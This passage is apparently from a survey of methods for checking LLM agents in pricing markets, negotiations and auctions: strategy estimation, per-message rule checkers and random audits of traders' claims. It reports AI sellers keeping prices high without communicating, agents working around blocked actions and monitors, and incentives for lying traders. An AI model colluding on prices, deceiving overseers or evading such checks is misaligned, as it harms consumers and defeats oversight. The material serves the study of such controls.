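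In the last 100 rounds, the first seller always charged 0.36. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and charged 0.347 in the rest, taking all the customers in those rounds. The first seller averaged about 87 a round and the second about 169. The first seller could have earned 246 in any one of the 100 rounds by charging 0.346. Whether that would have raised its profit in the long run depends on how the second seller would have reacted, and nobody tested this.

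Bichler and colleagues don't claim that such patterns are equilibria, and they leave the usual test for profitable deviations to later work.

Their other results suggest that some of these sellers would fail the test. A simple learning program that used the rival's past prices stayed one or two price steps below a Gemini seller and took 71 per cent of the joint profit over 300 rounds. The Gemini seller kept its price up for about 200 rounds before lowering it. A seller playing a best response would not have lost most of the market to an undercutting rival for that long.

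If a checker finds an equilibrium with high prices, a regulator should still take it as a warning, because sellers who reach it have no reason to leave. But a proof that no equilibrium keeps prices high doesn't rule out high prices, because agents that don't play equilibria can charge them anyway, as the trained Q-learning pairs did. To predict what particular agents will do, an analyst needs some description of their actual strategies.

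### Estimating a strategy from queries

The analyst can give the language model the same market state many times, record how often it chooses each price, and treat these frequencies as the language model's strategy. If there are 21 possible prices and the state consists of the two prices from the last round, there are 441 states. Estimating each probability to within 0.05 takes about 385 queries per state, or about 170,000 in all. The analyst can then account for the remaining error by using an interval for each probability.

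This works only if the agent's behaviour depends on nothing outside the state. If the agent keeps free-form notes, either it has to give them up or the analyst has to include them in the state, perhaps by sorting them into a few types such as "avoid a price war" and "undercut".

Bichler and colleagues took a different route with the Gemini sellers that gave probabilities every 25 rounds. They wrote a short formula that imitates how these sellers revise the probabilities. It gives each price *k* the score

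*v*ₖ − *β* × *φ*ₖ − *γ* × max(*k* − *m*, 0),

where *v*ₖ measures recent profit at that price, *φ*ₖ measures recent failures to sell, and *m* is the price the seller has used most often of late. Prices are numbered from lowest to highest, so the last term discourages prices above *m*. The formula favours prices with high scores, occasionally tries slightly higher ones, and keeps much of the previous distribution.

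On runs not used for fitting, the formula's final price differed from the Gemini seller's by 0.020 on average. Other simple rules were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The formula doesn't explain the sellers that saw the full price history, which were the ones that kept prices high.

A checker proves properties of the estimated strategy. Applying them to the real agent assumes that the two behave alike, even in situations that rarely come up, and a test for profitable deviations depends on those situations. An average error of 0.020 may also be too large for such a test, because one price step is 0.013 and a seller that is one step cheaper takes every customer in this market.

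The estimate can also go out of date when the owner changes a setting. In single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning turned off, two sellers with different forms of history charged the maximum price almost all the time and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price stayed near the maximum, but one seller took 96 per cent of the profit.

### Checking each message before delivery

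A third approach checks the agent's messages without changing the agent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that reads each message between two negotiating agents before passing it on. In a bargaining session, for example, every offer must carry the next turn number, the shares of a good can't add up to more than the whole, and neither agent can move the deadline. The program returns any message that breaks such a rule to its sender.

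Their main test has two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. If each gets all of its preferred good, their total value is 400. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75 per cent of the best total. The table shows the average percentage of the best total reached in negotiations that ended in agreement, with the standard deviation in brackets. There were 30 trials for each entry.

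| Model | Free text | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (10) | 76 (15) | 78 (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76 (9) | 84 (7) | 83 (6) |

The checks made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model. They hardly changed the average, which is unsurprising because an even split breaks none of the rules.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction with three bidders who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. As that bidder, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The proof that truthful bidding is best for a bidder still holds, because it doesn't predict what bidders will do. The errors were harmless here because any bid above 65 wins at a price of 65. But against a rival who bid 80, a bid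 of 75 would have lost an item worth 90 to the bidder.

The checker guarantees only that every delivered message obeys the written rules, and only if it reads messages correctly, which is difficult when they are free text. In one set of 30 negotiations, Albayaydh and Zhao's software counted three failures, but two had ended in agreement. An early version of their auction software treated the first number in a reply as the bid, even when that number was part of the model's reasoning.

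Albayaydh and Zhao call their method "deliberately much lighter-weight than full model checking", because it tests individual messages and doesn't prove properties of all the states a negotiation could reach. It also can't detect manipulation in a correctly formatted message. But the two methods can support each other. A model checker can prove what follows if agents make only permitted moves, and a program that blocks all other moves ensures that they do.

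Some rules concern facts that the receiver can't see, such as whether a trade is as safe as the trader claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, let a risk manager check such claims at random. Suppose a trader gains *V* if a bad proposal gets through and loses *L* if a check exposes it, and that true and false claims cost the same to write. Lying then doesn't pay if the probability of detection is at least

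*V* / (*V* + *L*).

If *V* is 10 and *L* is 20, detecting one lie in three is enough.

This claim assumes that the agent responds to incentives. In experiments with GPT-4.1, few bad proposals got through however often the risk manager checked, which suggests that the threat of checks had little effect. Approval of borderline but acceptable trades fell sharply when the trader could not attach claims to its proposals. That drop follows partly from the experiment's design, because the risk manager's rules reject most borderline proposals that come without claims.

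In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026), Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents in general, not just those in markets, and found no system that formally guarantees the safety of a whole task. They consider run-time checks the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty because each claim rests on one or two narrow studies.

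One problem is writing the rules correctly. On one benchmark, only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A checker could therefore perfectly enforce a rule that differs from the one intended.

Agents also find ways around blocked actions. Dantas and colleagues report that in one study of agents that handle transactions, a monitor stopped 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. A filter that stops sellers from discussing prices could fail in a similar way. The sellers in the experiments by Fish and colleagues kept prices above the competitive level even though they could not send messages.
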